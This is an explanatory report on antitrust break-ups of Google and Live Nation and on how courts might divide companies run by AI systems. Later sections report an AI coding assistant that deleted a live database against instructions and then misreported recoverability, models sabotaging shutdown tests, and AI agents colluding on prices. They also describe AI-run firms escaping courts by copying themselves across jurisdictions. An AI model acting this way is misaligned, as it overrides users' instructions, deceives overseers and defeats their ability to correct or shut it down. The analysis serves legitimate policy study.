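She relied heavily on the Microsoft causation test. She thought the department could not meet it because lawful causes had contributed too much to Google's monopolies. Google had invested heavily for years, bought companies with regulators' approval, including DoubleClick in 2008, and gained AdWords customers through its search engine. Brinkema admitted that her finding of illegal acquisition made the question "arguably closer" than in the search case, but the department still lost.

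Her two rulings are consistent, but they show how hard the Microsoft test is to meet. The department had argued in its *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) that a court should take away a monopoly that a company acquired illegally, and that earlier judges had been milder because Microsoft, and Google in search, had only kept theirs illegally. Brinkema accepted that ending the monopolies was a proper aim, according to a Department of Justice (2026) press release. But she thought conduct rules could achieve it by letting competitors in. If even an illegally acquired monopoly doesn't justify a sale, a government will rarely meet the test against a company that also has a good product.

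Her practical objections were about time and buyers. AdX is part of a Google system with more than 100 million lines of code, and moving comparable systems had taken five to eight years. Google could put all the conduct rules into effect within 15 months. The department disputed the estimate and said Google's own earlier studies of a sale showed that it was feasible.

The department also hadn't found a buyer. Montoya objects that interested companies did testify, but said they couldn't commit to buying AdX before examining it, which is normal in any large sale. It seems unreasonable to expect firm offers for a business that no court has put up for sale. Standard Oil and AT&T didn't need buyers for their break-ups because they gave the shares of the separated companies to their own shareholders. Google could do the same with AdX, but a new owner wouldn't solve the harder problem that AdX can't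 yet run without Google's computers.

At closing arguments in November 2025, Brinkema said that conduct rules could start while an appeal was pending, but that a divestiture probably could not be enforced as easily, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*. Her concern fits the Microsoft case, where the break-up order never took effect.

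| The government's request | Brinkema's decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of AdX | Refused. Google must send AdX bids to competing ad servers on the same terms as to DFP |
| Publication of DFP's auction code | Refused. Google must explain in documents how DFP chooses, and supply a data file for each advertisement |
| Later sale of the rest of DFP | Refused |
| Half of net revenue from AdX and DFP into a fund | Refused |
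| General bans on evasion and retaliation | Refused as too vague |
| Independent monitor | Granted, with less oversight than the government wanted |
| Fifteen-year term | Six years |

The order bans the tie, along with First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules. The government's expert estimated that ending the pricing rules alone would reduce AdX's 20 percent fee to about 16.6 percent, close to what competitors charge. Google must also connect AdX to Prebid, free software that lets a website collect bids from many exchanges at once. Publishers can take their data with them if they move to another ad server.

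### Can a judge police an algorithm?

The department's main argument for a sale was that nobody outside Google could tell whether it was obeying conduct rules. Google could delay competitors' bids by a fraction of a second, so they arrived too late to win. It could give other exchanges less information about the reader, which would make them bid less, or send them fewer bids from AdX. It could also adjust the formulas that choose between offers. Google's economist discussed 15 ways to recreate the effects of the illegal conduct and conceded that there might be others.

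These fears had some basis in Google's past. The department's brief cited a $22.5 million penalty that Google paid in 2012 over charges that it had violated an earlier privacy settlement with the FTC, and a €250 million French fine in 2024 for breaking binding commitments. The department also argued that fines don't hurt Google much. European regulators had fined Google a total of more than €8 billion, about as much as its parent, Alphabet, earns in a month.

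The department added that conduct rules could fail even if Google obeyed them, because publishers who suspected Google would find a way around them wouldn't pay to change ad servers, and investors with the same suspicion wouldn't finance new ones. All but one of the industry witnesses from outside Google told Brinkema that competition would not return while Google owned both products. The exception was the head of the website wikiHow, which got 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from a licensing deal with Google. Many of the others also had a stake in the outcome, since they competed with Google and would have gained from a sale. But the department's lead economist agreed, under Brinkema's questioning, that a sale would be unnecessary if the conduct rules were well written and well enforced.

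Brinkema answered that distrust is not a legal ground for taking someone's property. Courts presume that companies will obey their orders. If Google doesn't, she can punish it for contempt. It also faces a growing number of private lawsuits, which she compared to "swords of Damocles". She added that the wish for "guaranteed certainty" could not justify a sale either, according to National Law Review.

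She did give the monitor considerable powers, including access to Google's source code, documents and employees. The data file should also help, because it must list the competing prices for each advertisement, any adjustments DFP made to them, and why the winner won. If Google changed its formula to mark down another exchange's bids, the adjustment ought to appear there. A delay would be harder to catch, since a bid that arrived too late might not appear in the file. Google estimates that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second, according to Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, so the monitor will have to rely on samples and statistics.

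The weakest part of her answer is her refusal to ban evasion in general. Federal rules require an order to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, since people can go to jail for disobeying it, and Mehta had rejected similar wording for the same reason. The order still covers some kinds of evasion, because Google may not recreate the tie by other means. But the department had complained that nobody could list all the tricks in advance, and a specific order works less well against tricks nobody has thought of yet.

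None of this was in force by late November 2026. In October the two sides filed a joint draft of the final judgment with their competing versions side by side, as AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* describes. They agreed on the main remedies but not on who should nominate the monitor. The department wanted the connection to Prebid within six months, while Google wanted 12. Google also asked for up to two more years to apply the rules outside the United States. The two sides were still working on the judgment in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Google's antitrust troubles aren't over*, and it will take effect 60 days after Brinkema signs it. Google has said it will appeal the finding of liability. The department called the ruling a victory but did not rule out its own appeal over the break-up, as Koenig noted in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix,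 Leaves Room For Appeal* (2026).

### Live Nation and the states

The government kept trying to break up Google, but the judges refused to order it. The Justice Department gave up its case against Live Nation in the middle of the trial, and the states that had sued alongside it continued and won.

Live Nation promotes concerts and controls many of the country's large outdoor amphitheaters. The Justice Department allowed it to merge with Ticketmaster in 2010 under a consent decree that forbade the company to retaliate against venues that used another ticket seller. By 2019 the department was accusing it of such retaliation. In May 2024 the department and a group of states asked a federal court in Manhattan to break up the company, and more states joined later that year, bringing the total to 39 and the District of Columbia. At the trial in March 2026, a founder of the ticket seller SeatGeek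 testified that venues had "extreme concerns" about retaliation if they left Ticketmaster, according to Uebelacker's *DOJ settles antitrust suit with Live Nation, Ticketmaster*.

On March 9, about a week into the trial, the department told Judge Arun Subramanian that it had settled. He had not known that a deal was done, and he ordered Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, and senior antitrust officials to appear the next morning and explain themselves.

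Under the settlement, Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, pay $280 million into a fund for the states, and limit Ticketmaster's service fees to 15 percent at its own amphitheaters. Outside promoters could sell up to half of their tickets through other companies, and new exclusive ticketing contracts could last no more than four years. The old decree would be extended for eight years. Reports differ on the only term that resembles a structural remedy. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, describes it as the sale of 13 venues, but Scannell (2026), in *Jury finds Live Nation and Ticketmaster operated as a monopoly*, writes that the company would give up exclusive booking agreements with 13 amphitheaters, a much smaller concession.

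The politics behind the settlement are still coming out. A few weeks before it, the department's leaders pushed out Gail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division, who was known for taking a hard line in her cases. The Tunney Act requires a judge to review such settlements and the company to disclose its contacts with the government about them. On October 22 Live Nation amended its disclosure to add contacts with the White House that it had not reported, including a call between Trump and Rapino in February.

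Balls and Strikes' *Donald Trump Really Wanted Your Concert Tickets to Be More Expensive* (2026), a critical commentary, claims that the president helped get rid of the case. The order of events fits that claim, but a call in February doesn't show what the two men agreed or whether the department would have settled without it. During the AT&T case, Ronald Reagan's cabinet wanted him to stop the trial, but he left the decision to the Antitrust Division. If the claim about Trump is right, Live Nation found a way around the division, which AT&T had sought without success.

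The department defends its deal by arguing that it would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, as Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports. This is a fair point about break-ups, since Live Nation will appeal any order to divide it. But the advantage has shrunk, because Subramanian, who had hoped to finish reviewing the settlement by October, still had not approved it on November 24, more than eight months after it was announced.

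Most of the states refused to sign. A coalition of 33 states and the District of Columbia, with attorneys general from both parties, continued the trial with their own lawyers. They could legally do so because the Clayton Act of 1914 lets states and private parties ask for court orders against antitrust violations. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that these orders can include a forced sale.

On April 15, 2026, the jury unanimously found for the states on all the main federal claims. It found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had monopolized large amphitheaters and required artists who wanted to play in them to use its promotion business. It also found that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket. The law triples that to $5.16, but the total may be modest for a company of this size. Live Nation says the finding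 covers only tickets for 257 venues in some states over five years, and it puts the damages at less than $150 million before tripling, according to CelebrityAccess' *Live Nation Remedies Trial Could Run Into 2027* (2026).

Subramanian will decide whether to break up Live Nation in a trial without a jury, which could begin in February 2027. The states want him to make the company divest Ticketmaster. If he won't, they want it to sell more venues and open its ticketing systems to competitors. He must first rule on Live Nation's requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Houghton expects appeals to delay any break-up into 2028.

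The states have a better chance here than the government had against Google. Live Nation and Ticketmaster were separate companies until 2010, so a judge can see where to divide them, and ticketing can stand alone as a business. Subramanian doesn't have to follow the D.C. Circuit's Microsoft ruling, because his decisions go to a different appeals court, but Brinkema followed it even though she didn't have to either. Live Nation can argue that Ticketmaster was the country's leading ticket seller long before the merger and would still be a monopoly under a new owner.

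Even without a break-up, the verdict shows how much a second enforcer can matter. When the Justice Department stopped seeking to divide Microsoft in 2001, the states that continued the case won little more than the federal settlement. The Live Nation states had an advantage because the department left after the trial had started, with evidence and witnesses ready. They might have struggled to carry the case if the department had settled two years earlier. Its settlement still affects them, because Live Nation can tell Subramanian that federal officials consider a break-up unnecessary.

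### What the refusals have in common

| | Government sues | Ruling on liability | Decision on break-up | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | Guilty, August 2024 | Refused, September 2025 | Appeal hearing in January 2027 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Not guilty, November 2025 | None needed | Appeal hearing in January 2027 |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | Guilty, April 2025 | Refused, September 2026 | Waiting for the final judgment |
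| Live Nation | May 2024 | Guilty, April 2026 | Trial as early as February 2027 | Verdict under challenge |

Courts have now ruled on three federal attempts to break up large technology companies and rejected all of them, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out. In each case the market changed during the litigation. TikTok grew into a serious competitor to Facebook, and AI companies began to answer questions that people used to ask Google. Brinkema thought AI could also disrupt advertising on websites, though she accepted that it had made less difference there so far.

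The department had told her that AI was more likely to strengthen Google. The company invests heavily in AI, and its AI products were already drawing readers away from the websites that sell advertising space. It is not yet clear which prediction is right, but the uncertainty helps Google, because the government has to prove that a break-up is necessary and a judge who doubts it will usually decline to order one.

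The lack of a buyer mattered mainly in the advertising case. Nobody doubted that Instagram could be a separate business, and several companies had shown interest in Chrome. Mehta and Brinkema were also generally reluctant to break up working software when they could instead impose rules and change them later. Oil refineries and telephone exchanges were easier to divide because the boundaries between them were visible.

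The prospect of an appeal affects these cases before anyone files one. A break-up that waits three years for the higher courts will divide a company quite different from the one the judge studied. Conduct rules are supposed to be quicker, but so far they have also been slow.

The FTC's case against Amazon and the Justice Department's case against Apple have not reached trial. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, claiming that it punishes sellers for offering lower prices elsewhere and pushes them into paying for its warehouses and delivery. The Justice Department and another group of states sued Apple in March 2024, alleging that its restrictions on apps, messaging, digital wallets and smartwatches make it hard to leave the iPhone. Both companies built most of the businesses in dispute themselves, so if they lose, the government will face the same problem it had with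 Chrome.

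## Could a court divide a company controlled by AI?

Every company in the earlier cases had managers who could carry out a judge's order or go to jail for refusing. Standard Oil's directors distributed its subsidiaries' shares, and AT&T's managers spent two years dividing their own network. A court has the same power over the property of a company run by AI systems, but there may be nobody at the company it can threaten with jail. How much that matters depends on how much control people have kept.

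### Three degrees of AI control

In a supervised company, AI systems run the business, but human owners or directors can overrule them and sometimes do. In a rubber-stamp company, people still hold the offices and sign the documents, but they approve whatever the AI systems propose because they can't check the reasoning or keep up with the pace. In an autonomous company, nobody can overrule the AI systems.

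AI has already run small businesses under human supervision. For about a month in the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. Newer models mostly stopped the losses in a second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which had helped run the shop, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000, on average, over a simulated year of running a vending business. These businesses are very simple, and Anthropic's staff could have closed the real one at any time.

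Rubber-stamp companies are harder to count because they look like any other company from the outside. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that most software engineers already let AI agents finish a task in their own way and step in only if the result is unsatisfactory. If the same habit spread to pricing, contracts and hiring, a board could keep all its legal powers but rarely use them.

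There is no public example of a large autonomous company, but American law may already allow one.

### How a company could have no humans in charge

The law professor Shawn Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes a method that uses a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners, called members, run it under a private contract called an operating agreement, and the law lets them put almost anything in that contract. The method has four steps:

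1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the computers and the rights to the software to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue people. The AI system has no legal rights of its own, but it decides how the company uses the company's rights.

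The last step is disputed. Under the model law behind more than 20 states' LLC statutes, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days. But the operating agreement can change either limit, as Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. Matt Scherer, his main critic, replies that New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and that courts would not accept a result that legislators never intended. Bayern answers that the same New York statute sets conditions under which a company without members can continue, so the definition can't rule one out. He is probably right that an LLC can go without members for a while. It is less clear that legislators planning for a gap between owners meant to let a company go without members permanently.

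Bayern has a second method that avoids this argument. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company always has a member, so the time limit never starts. Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that a company can last without members, but he accepts that the two-company method would probably work in nearly every state.

Both methods require the founder to give the business away, which the shareholders of a valuable monopoly are unlikely to do. Another of Bayern's examples is closer to how a large company might lose human control. Suppose an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a small fee to join. Any new decision needs the consent of 990 of them, and 20 have promised in advance to vote no on everything. At most 980 can agree, so the AI system stays in charge even though the company has human owners.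 A corporation with millions of scattered shareholders could be in a similar position if its charter required a larger majority than anyone could assemble.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human, a protection that LLCs lack. But LoPucki points out that Delaware also lets a corporation's charter replace the board with something else. To test this, he formed a corporation called BA 230 that has an LLC as its manager and no board. The state accepted the papers, but a judge might not uphold the arrangement. Stock exchanges also require listed companies to have independent directors, so a public company could not easily copy BA 230.

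### Hiding and moving

LoPucki wrote his article because Bayern's idea alarmed him. Most American states don't ask who owns or controls the companies they register, so they can't tell whether the controller is human. Congress has since required companies to report their owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Operating agreements are private too. Bayern adds that an opponent would have to discover and prove the arrangement, and that the people behind it could rewrite the agreement before a trial.

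An AI-controlled company could also try to escape a court by moving. A company can register in one place and do business in another, and the law of the place where it registered usually governs who may control it. Standard Oil used this freedom when it moved to New Jersey. An AI-controlled company could copy its software to another country, form a new company there and dissolve the old one, while human controllers would have to leave the country themselves. Forming a company can be quick. Delaware, for example, will do it within an hour for a fee of $1,000.

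Copying the software also makes the business harder to destroy. LoPucki imagines copies in three jurisdictions, each controlling its own company. A court might revoke one company's charter and seize the assets of another, but the third could keep operating and make more copies of the software.

Bayern thinks critics exaggerate the danger, because software can already do almost all of this with one willing human who signs whatever it produces. LoPucki answers that removing the human makes the company more ruthless and harder to deter, because nobody has to fear prison or the disapproval of friends. LoPucki has the better argument on the narrow question of enforcing a court order, since a judge can find and threaten the willing human if there is one.

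LoPucki's fears about companies hiding and moving apply best to a small online business. A company that dominates an industry has buildings, bank accounts and customers in the country that wants to divide it. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any property within its borders and can require companies to obey it if they want to do business there. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that governments can control access to American customers and to computing power. A monopolist could quickly move its registration abroad, but it would still have to obey American courts or give up its American sales.

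### State laws against AI personhood

Several states have tried to settle the question by declaring that AI systems can't be legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho's bill covered AI almost incidentally, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* explains, because it also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Tennessee's legislature passed one in April. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed the bill, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

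Supporters of bans on AI personhood worry that a company could blame its own wrongdoing on an AI system if the system counted as a person, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports. That fear is sensible, but the bans don't address Bayern's methods, because in his examples the LLC is the legal person and the software needs no legal status.

As introduced, two bills, one in the Missouri House of Representatives and one in the Ohio Legislature, would also bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. A court could use such a law against a company that openly named an AI system as its manager. But a rubber-stamp company would already comply, because all its officers are human. The law might produce more rubber-stamp companies, since the easiest way to obey it is to appoint someone to sign what the AI system proposes.

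### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would rather register AI-run companies than ban them. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems manage. The owners must put their names in a public registry. The company receives a secret digital key, which the owners give to an AI manager, and only an action that carries the key counts legally as the company's. The manager can issue keys with narrower powers to other AI systems, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A bank or supplier checks each key against the registry before dealing with the company.

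The company is legally responsible for everything done with its keys. It can't avoid liability by arguing that one of its AI systems exceeded its instructions, because that system has no legal identity separate from the company's. The manager therefore has good reason to be careful about which other systems get a key.

Under the proposal, penalties are meant to influence AI systems because a system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and a fine takes them away. A system that plans competently should therefore avoid breaking the law when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, even if it isn't conscious and feels no fear. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation that lets skeptics see how language models respond as legal penalties change, though a model may choose differently when running a real company.

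Penalties would have to be large. Suppose an illegal contract would earn a company $10 million, and the chance of getting caught is 30 percent. A fine of $20 million has an expected cost of only $6 million, so the contract is still worth signing. The fine must exceed about $33 million to deter a manager who cares only about expected profit. Human managers might refuse the contract even if the fine were much smaller, because they could also go to prison.

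One objection is that an AI system might behave well until it had enough power to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could confiscate a disobedient A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would help restrain it because they benefit from an orderly economy. This reply is weakest against a monopolist because it assumes many companies of roughly similar strength, and a government usually considers a break-up only when a company has no comparable rivals.

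The registry would still help a court. A judge could see who owned the company and which key had authorized each action. If Congress gave courts the power, a judge might also order the registry to cancel the old keys and issue new ones to the managers of each successor. None of this would work if the company could stay out of the registry. Arbel and colleagues accept that many companies would stay out if they could, so they want the law to require AI agents to register and the businesses that deal with them to check that they have.

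### What a judge could do

| | Supervised company | Rubber-stamp company | Autonomous company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the order names | The company and its directors | The company, its directors and the people who run its computers | The company and any company that owns it |
| Who risks punishment for contempt | Anyone in charge who refuses | Officers, unless they truly can't comply | The company, and outsiders who knowingly help it disobey |
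| What the court can seize | Shares, property and bank accounts | The same, though staff may lack the passwords | Whatever is within the court's reach |
| Who supplies evidence | Managers, competitors and customers | Mostly competitors, customers and computer records | Competitors, customers, banks and computing suppliers |

Dividing a company whose directors still supervise its AI systems would present few new problems. The directors can order the systems to prepare a division, and the judge can punish the directors if they don't. AI systems that write code well might speed up the work, including the slow transfer of software that worried Judge Brinkema in the Google advertising case. Someone independent would still have to check any plan the company's AI drafted.

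In a rubber-stamp company, an officer may escape punishment for disobeying a court order by showing that obeying it was impossible. That defense usually fails if the officer made it impossible, for instance by giving an AI system the only working passwords. Prosecutors might have trouble proving who did that, and when. A judge could reduce the risk of such a lockout by ordering the company, early in the case, to keep at least one human able to take over each important system.

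Civil contempt, which pressures a company to obey, does not require proof that anyone meant to disobey. A judge could therefore fine an autonomous company every day without deciding whether software can have intentions. Such fines can grow quickly. In 2023 a federal judge fined Twitter $50,000 for the first day it failed to give prosecutors records and doubled the fine each day after that. Twitter handed over the records three days late and owed $350,000. If it had withheld the records for 15 days, the total would have passed $1.6 billion. Criminal contempt punishes willful defiance, so it would be much harder to use against a company with no human decision-maker.

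If fines failed, the judge could act without the company's help. Federal rules allow a court to transfer title to property in its district without the owner's signature. The judge could also appoint a receiver, a person who takes over a company on the court's behalf. The receiver would have to take control of the bank accounts and rented computers before the AI system could move the money or lock people out, and so would need help from banks and computing suppliers more than from the company's officers.

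Ignoring the lawsuit wouldn't help the company either. As Bayern points out, a company that doesn't answer a complaint can lose by default, so its software would at least have to hire a lawyer when one is needed.

An autonomous company might have no shareholders to receive the new companies' shares. If two companies were each other's only owners, as in Bayern's second method, handing out the shares would leave the same pair in control of everything. The court would have to sell the new companies to outside buyers and then decide who should get the money.

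Reliable evidence would be hard to get even from a company with human officers. In an American lawsuit, a company must choose someone to answer questions under oath on its behalf. At a rubber-stamp company, that witness might have to get the answers from the AI system. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing, then falsely claimed that nobody could recover the data. An investigator would therefore want computer records that the AI system could not have altered.

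The investigator also could not read the model's plans from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, because nobody can yet reliably work out from them what the model will do. A monitor like Google's would therefore have to learn mostly by testing the model and watching how it behaves, rather than by reading code.

### Would the successors compete?

Unlike a refinery, a model can be copied, so a court could give every successor company a full set of its weights. Each company would start with an experienced manager, but copies of the same model would be setting prices for companies that are supposed to compete. This could discourage competition much as Standard Oil's common shareholders did after 1911, even if every successor had different owners.

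Suppose two successors can each charge a high price or a low one. If both charge the high price, each earns $50 million. If one undercuts the other, it earns $70 million and the other earns $20 million. If both charge the low price, each earns $35 million. An ordinary manager will cut the price, because that pays more whatever the other company does. A model that knows its competitor is an exact copy may instead expect the copy to make the same decision. It would then be choosing between $50 million each and $35 million each, so it would charge the high price.

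LoPucki argued in 2018 that copies of one program may be able to cooperate without any agreement because each can predict the others by examining its own code. He had no experiment to support this, and successor companies would not run exact copies for long, because each would have its own customers, instructions and records. Arbel and colleagues give the example of two copies of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, and it is hard to say whether they would cooperate or fight.

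Price experiments show that programs can avoid competing even when they aren't copies of each other. Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by giving two simulated sellers simple programs that tried different prices and learned which ones earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. On a scale where 0 is the profit from full competition and 100 is a monopoly's profit, their profits averaged about 85. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

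The score fell to 64 with three sellers and 56 with four, which is a reason to create more than two successors. The programs also needed about 850,000 rounds of practice on average, which would take eight years for a company that changed its prices every five minutes.

Language models learn much faster because their training data already includes a lot about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and profits and could write notes for later rounds. Their prices stayed above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions affected those prices greatly. Prices were higher when the copies were warned not to harm profits than when they were told that a lower price could attract more customers. The owners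 of a successor company could therefore influence how hard its model competed, but they might also discourage competition by accident.

A more blatant case occurred in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, in a version where several AI agents competed. Andon Labs had told the agents to do whatever it took to make the most money. Claude Opus 4.6 contacted three competitors and got them to agree on prices, including $2.50 for standard items. Real companies that did this would be breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, and the messages would be excellent evidence. But matching prices without any contact is usually legal, because section 1 requires an agreement, and copies of one model might be able to match prices without sending a message.

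In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had 12 copies of one model play a game in which each could give away some of its money and the recipient got double that amount. The richest half survived each generation, and new copies learned from their strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, but groups of GPT-4o did not, so being copies of the same model was not enough to make them cooperate.

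Telling a model that it is facing itself can also change its behavior. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had models play a game in which everyone gains if all contribute to a shared fund, but each player does better by holding back. They told some models that the other player was another AI agent, and others that it was the same model. The second group sometimes contributed more and sometimes less than the first, depending on their other instructions.

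Arbel and colleagues also look for evidence in shutdown tests by Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Several models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models treat the survival of their copies as partly their own. But the wording may only have made the shutdown sound more final.

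These experiments were all small, and most used models that companies have since replaced. They give reason to suspect that successor companies running the same model would avoid competing, but they don't show that this would always happen. A court could monitor prices after the division and keep the power to change its order.

Fines would be hard to target effectively if the copies did cooperate. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, who are each happy as long as one of them succeeds. Punishing Anna for Betty's crime achieves nothing, and Anna may even confess to protect her sister, so the law has to punish both. A court that did the same to two successor companies would make one company's shareholders pay for what the other had done, and they would reasonably object that the break-up was supposed to separate the two companies.

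### Where to divide an AI company

Suppose one company designs computer chips, rents out data centers, trains AI models and sells applications that use them. A judge could make each business a separate company. As with the local telephone companies after 1984, a data center company that no longer owned a model would have less reason to give other companies' models worse service. But each new company might still dominate its own industry, and the split could raise prices, as economists warned in the Microsoft case.

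If the same AI model kept managing all four companies, that could also undo much of the benefit of the breakup. The copy at the data center company might favor the copy at the model company, even though the two companies had unconnected owners.

If the company were divided by function, an independent data center company could switch off a model that defied a court, because an AI system can't run without computing power. Dividing a telephone company offered no such advantage. The shutoff only works if humans or a different AI system manage the data centers.

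The judge could instead create several complete AI companies, each with a copy of the model, a share of the data centers and some of the researchers. They could compete for the same customers from the first day. IG Farben's main successors were also complete companies, but they had different managers. The AI companies would all have the same model making their decisions unless the court also replaced it.

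Replacing the controlling model deals most directly with the problem of copies. The court could order each successor to use a model from a different developer, or to train its own on different data. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments might require variety in how developers train models, so that AI systems don't all have the same goals. American regulators have already made companies delete models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to destroy facial recognition software it had built with customers' pictures.

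The new model might not know the business as well, and its mistakes in the first few months could be expensive. Few developers make the best models, so a successor company might have to let a competitor's model make its decisions. It is also hard to prove that nobody has kept a copy of the old model. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen weights without money or computing power to "DNA in a test tube". The comparison is fair, but someone with a spare data center might run them.

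Different models might still learn to keep prices high, as Calvano's programs did. A judge who wanted real competition would probably need more than two successors, each with a separate owner and a different controlling model, and data centers that none of them controlled. The original model would have to lose control before the division began, or it could decide which successor got the best assets. Enforcing the ban on sharing a model would require years of inspecting each company's systems to make sure the old model had not come back, and courts have usually ordered break-ups to avoid that kind of supervision.

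## Would governments keep the will and the leverage?

A court can seize property from a company that AI systems run. But officials first have to bring the case, and then the government has to bear the cost of enforcing the order. A pessimist could argue that neither will happen:

1. Past break-ups worked because the state could do without the company's cooperation.
2. They needed officials whom the company could not capture, meaning win over to its own interests.
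3. They needed rivals, employees and customers who could act against the company.
4. A company controlled by capable AI could weaken all of these.
5. A government might therefore lose its power over such a company before it tried to use it.

The first premise is mostly wrong historically. AT&T's own managers carried out the Bell break-up, and the Supreme Court would not risk interrupting the supply of Standard's oil. Only the Allied occupiers of Germany and Japan could just take companies over. American governments succeeded because they could make refusing worse than complying for the people running the companies.

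The second premise is too strong. AT&T won over the Defense Department in the 1950s and again in 1981, but in 1981 it could not persuade the official who made the decision. One independent enforcer may be enough to keep a case going, as the states showed when they continued the Live Nation case alone.

These corrections help a government facing a supervised company, whose human managers may also prefer to obey. They make the government's task harder with a rubber-stamp company, and harder still with an autonomous one, which has no such managers.

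### Whether competition law would still work

In *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked more narrowly whether the European Union's competition law would still work as AI advanced. They set four conditions: the law has to cover the conduct; courts have to apply it as legislators intended; regulators need the independence, money and expertise to prove a violation; and the remedy has to repair the harm. They considered how six features of AI development would affect these conditions.

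| Feature | Enforcement is easier with | Enforcement is harder with |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Less capable systems | Systems that can hide a cartel or a company's market power |
| Speed of development | Gradual progress | Sudden progress that the law did not foresee |
| Scarcest input | Computing power | Data or skilled people |
| Design | Many separate services | One agent pursuing its own goals |
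| Number of developers | One clear leader | Dozens of similar companies |
| Type of developer | A private company | A state, or a company that acts as one |

Very capable AI could also help regulators indirectly, by making its owner so rich that the public demands action. But if that wealth were less visible, the company might use it to win over the regulators instead.

Computing power suits a break-up because regulators can measure it and transfer it to another company. Employees and personal data are harder to transfer, since employees may quit and privacy law limits what a court can do with the data. An AI system made up of many separate services is also easier to divide than a single agent, because the company could sell one service and a regulator could monitor the messages between them. Courts could give each successor company a copy of a single agent, but the copies might not compete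 with each other.

The row on the number of developers is less convincing. A government can more easily prove that a lone leader has market power, but such a company has no strong rivals to supply witnesses or take over its customers. Hua and Belfield accept that one developer could gather enough wealth and power to weaken enforcement.

They concluded that competition law would remain strong in many scenarios. Their analysis mostly concerns companies that use AI to avoid the law, so it fits supervised and rubber-stamp companies best. The single agent they describe comes closest to an autonomous company, and they were less hopeful about dividing it.

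### A company the public can't switch off

An organization can keep legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to the computers it runs on, but depend on the system too much to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of dependence in finance, communications, logistics and medicine. People gradually forget how to do jobs they no longer do, so stopping the system becomes more disruptive.

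Suppose an AI company schedules all of a country's freight trains, and every day without the service costs the public $1 billion. If the railways need 60 days to set up another system, shutting the company down would cost $60 billion, and a government would tolerate a lot of misconduct before doing that. If a competitor's system could take over in two days, the cost would be $2 billion, and the government's threat of a shutdown would be much more believable.

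This dependence would protect a company whether AI ran it autonomously or under human supervision, and it protected Bell long before AI. Capable AI could make the problem worse by spreading such dependence across many industries at once.

It isn't inevitable, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent backup systems, people who keep the old skills, and tested plans for switching over. These precautions cost money every year and seem wasteful until someone needs them, so companies under pressure to cut costs will probably skip them unless a regulator requires them.

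### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that citizens could gradually lose influence over the state even if no AI system ever seized power. Citizens have influence partly because they vote and partly because the state needs them to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff its offices and courts. If AI systems did most of this work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, the state would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, even if they kept all their formal rights.

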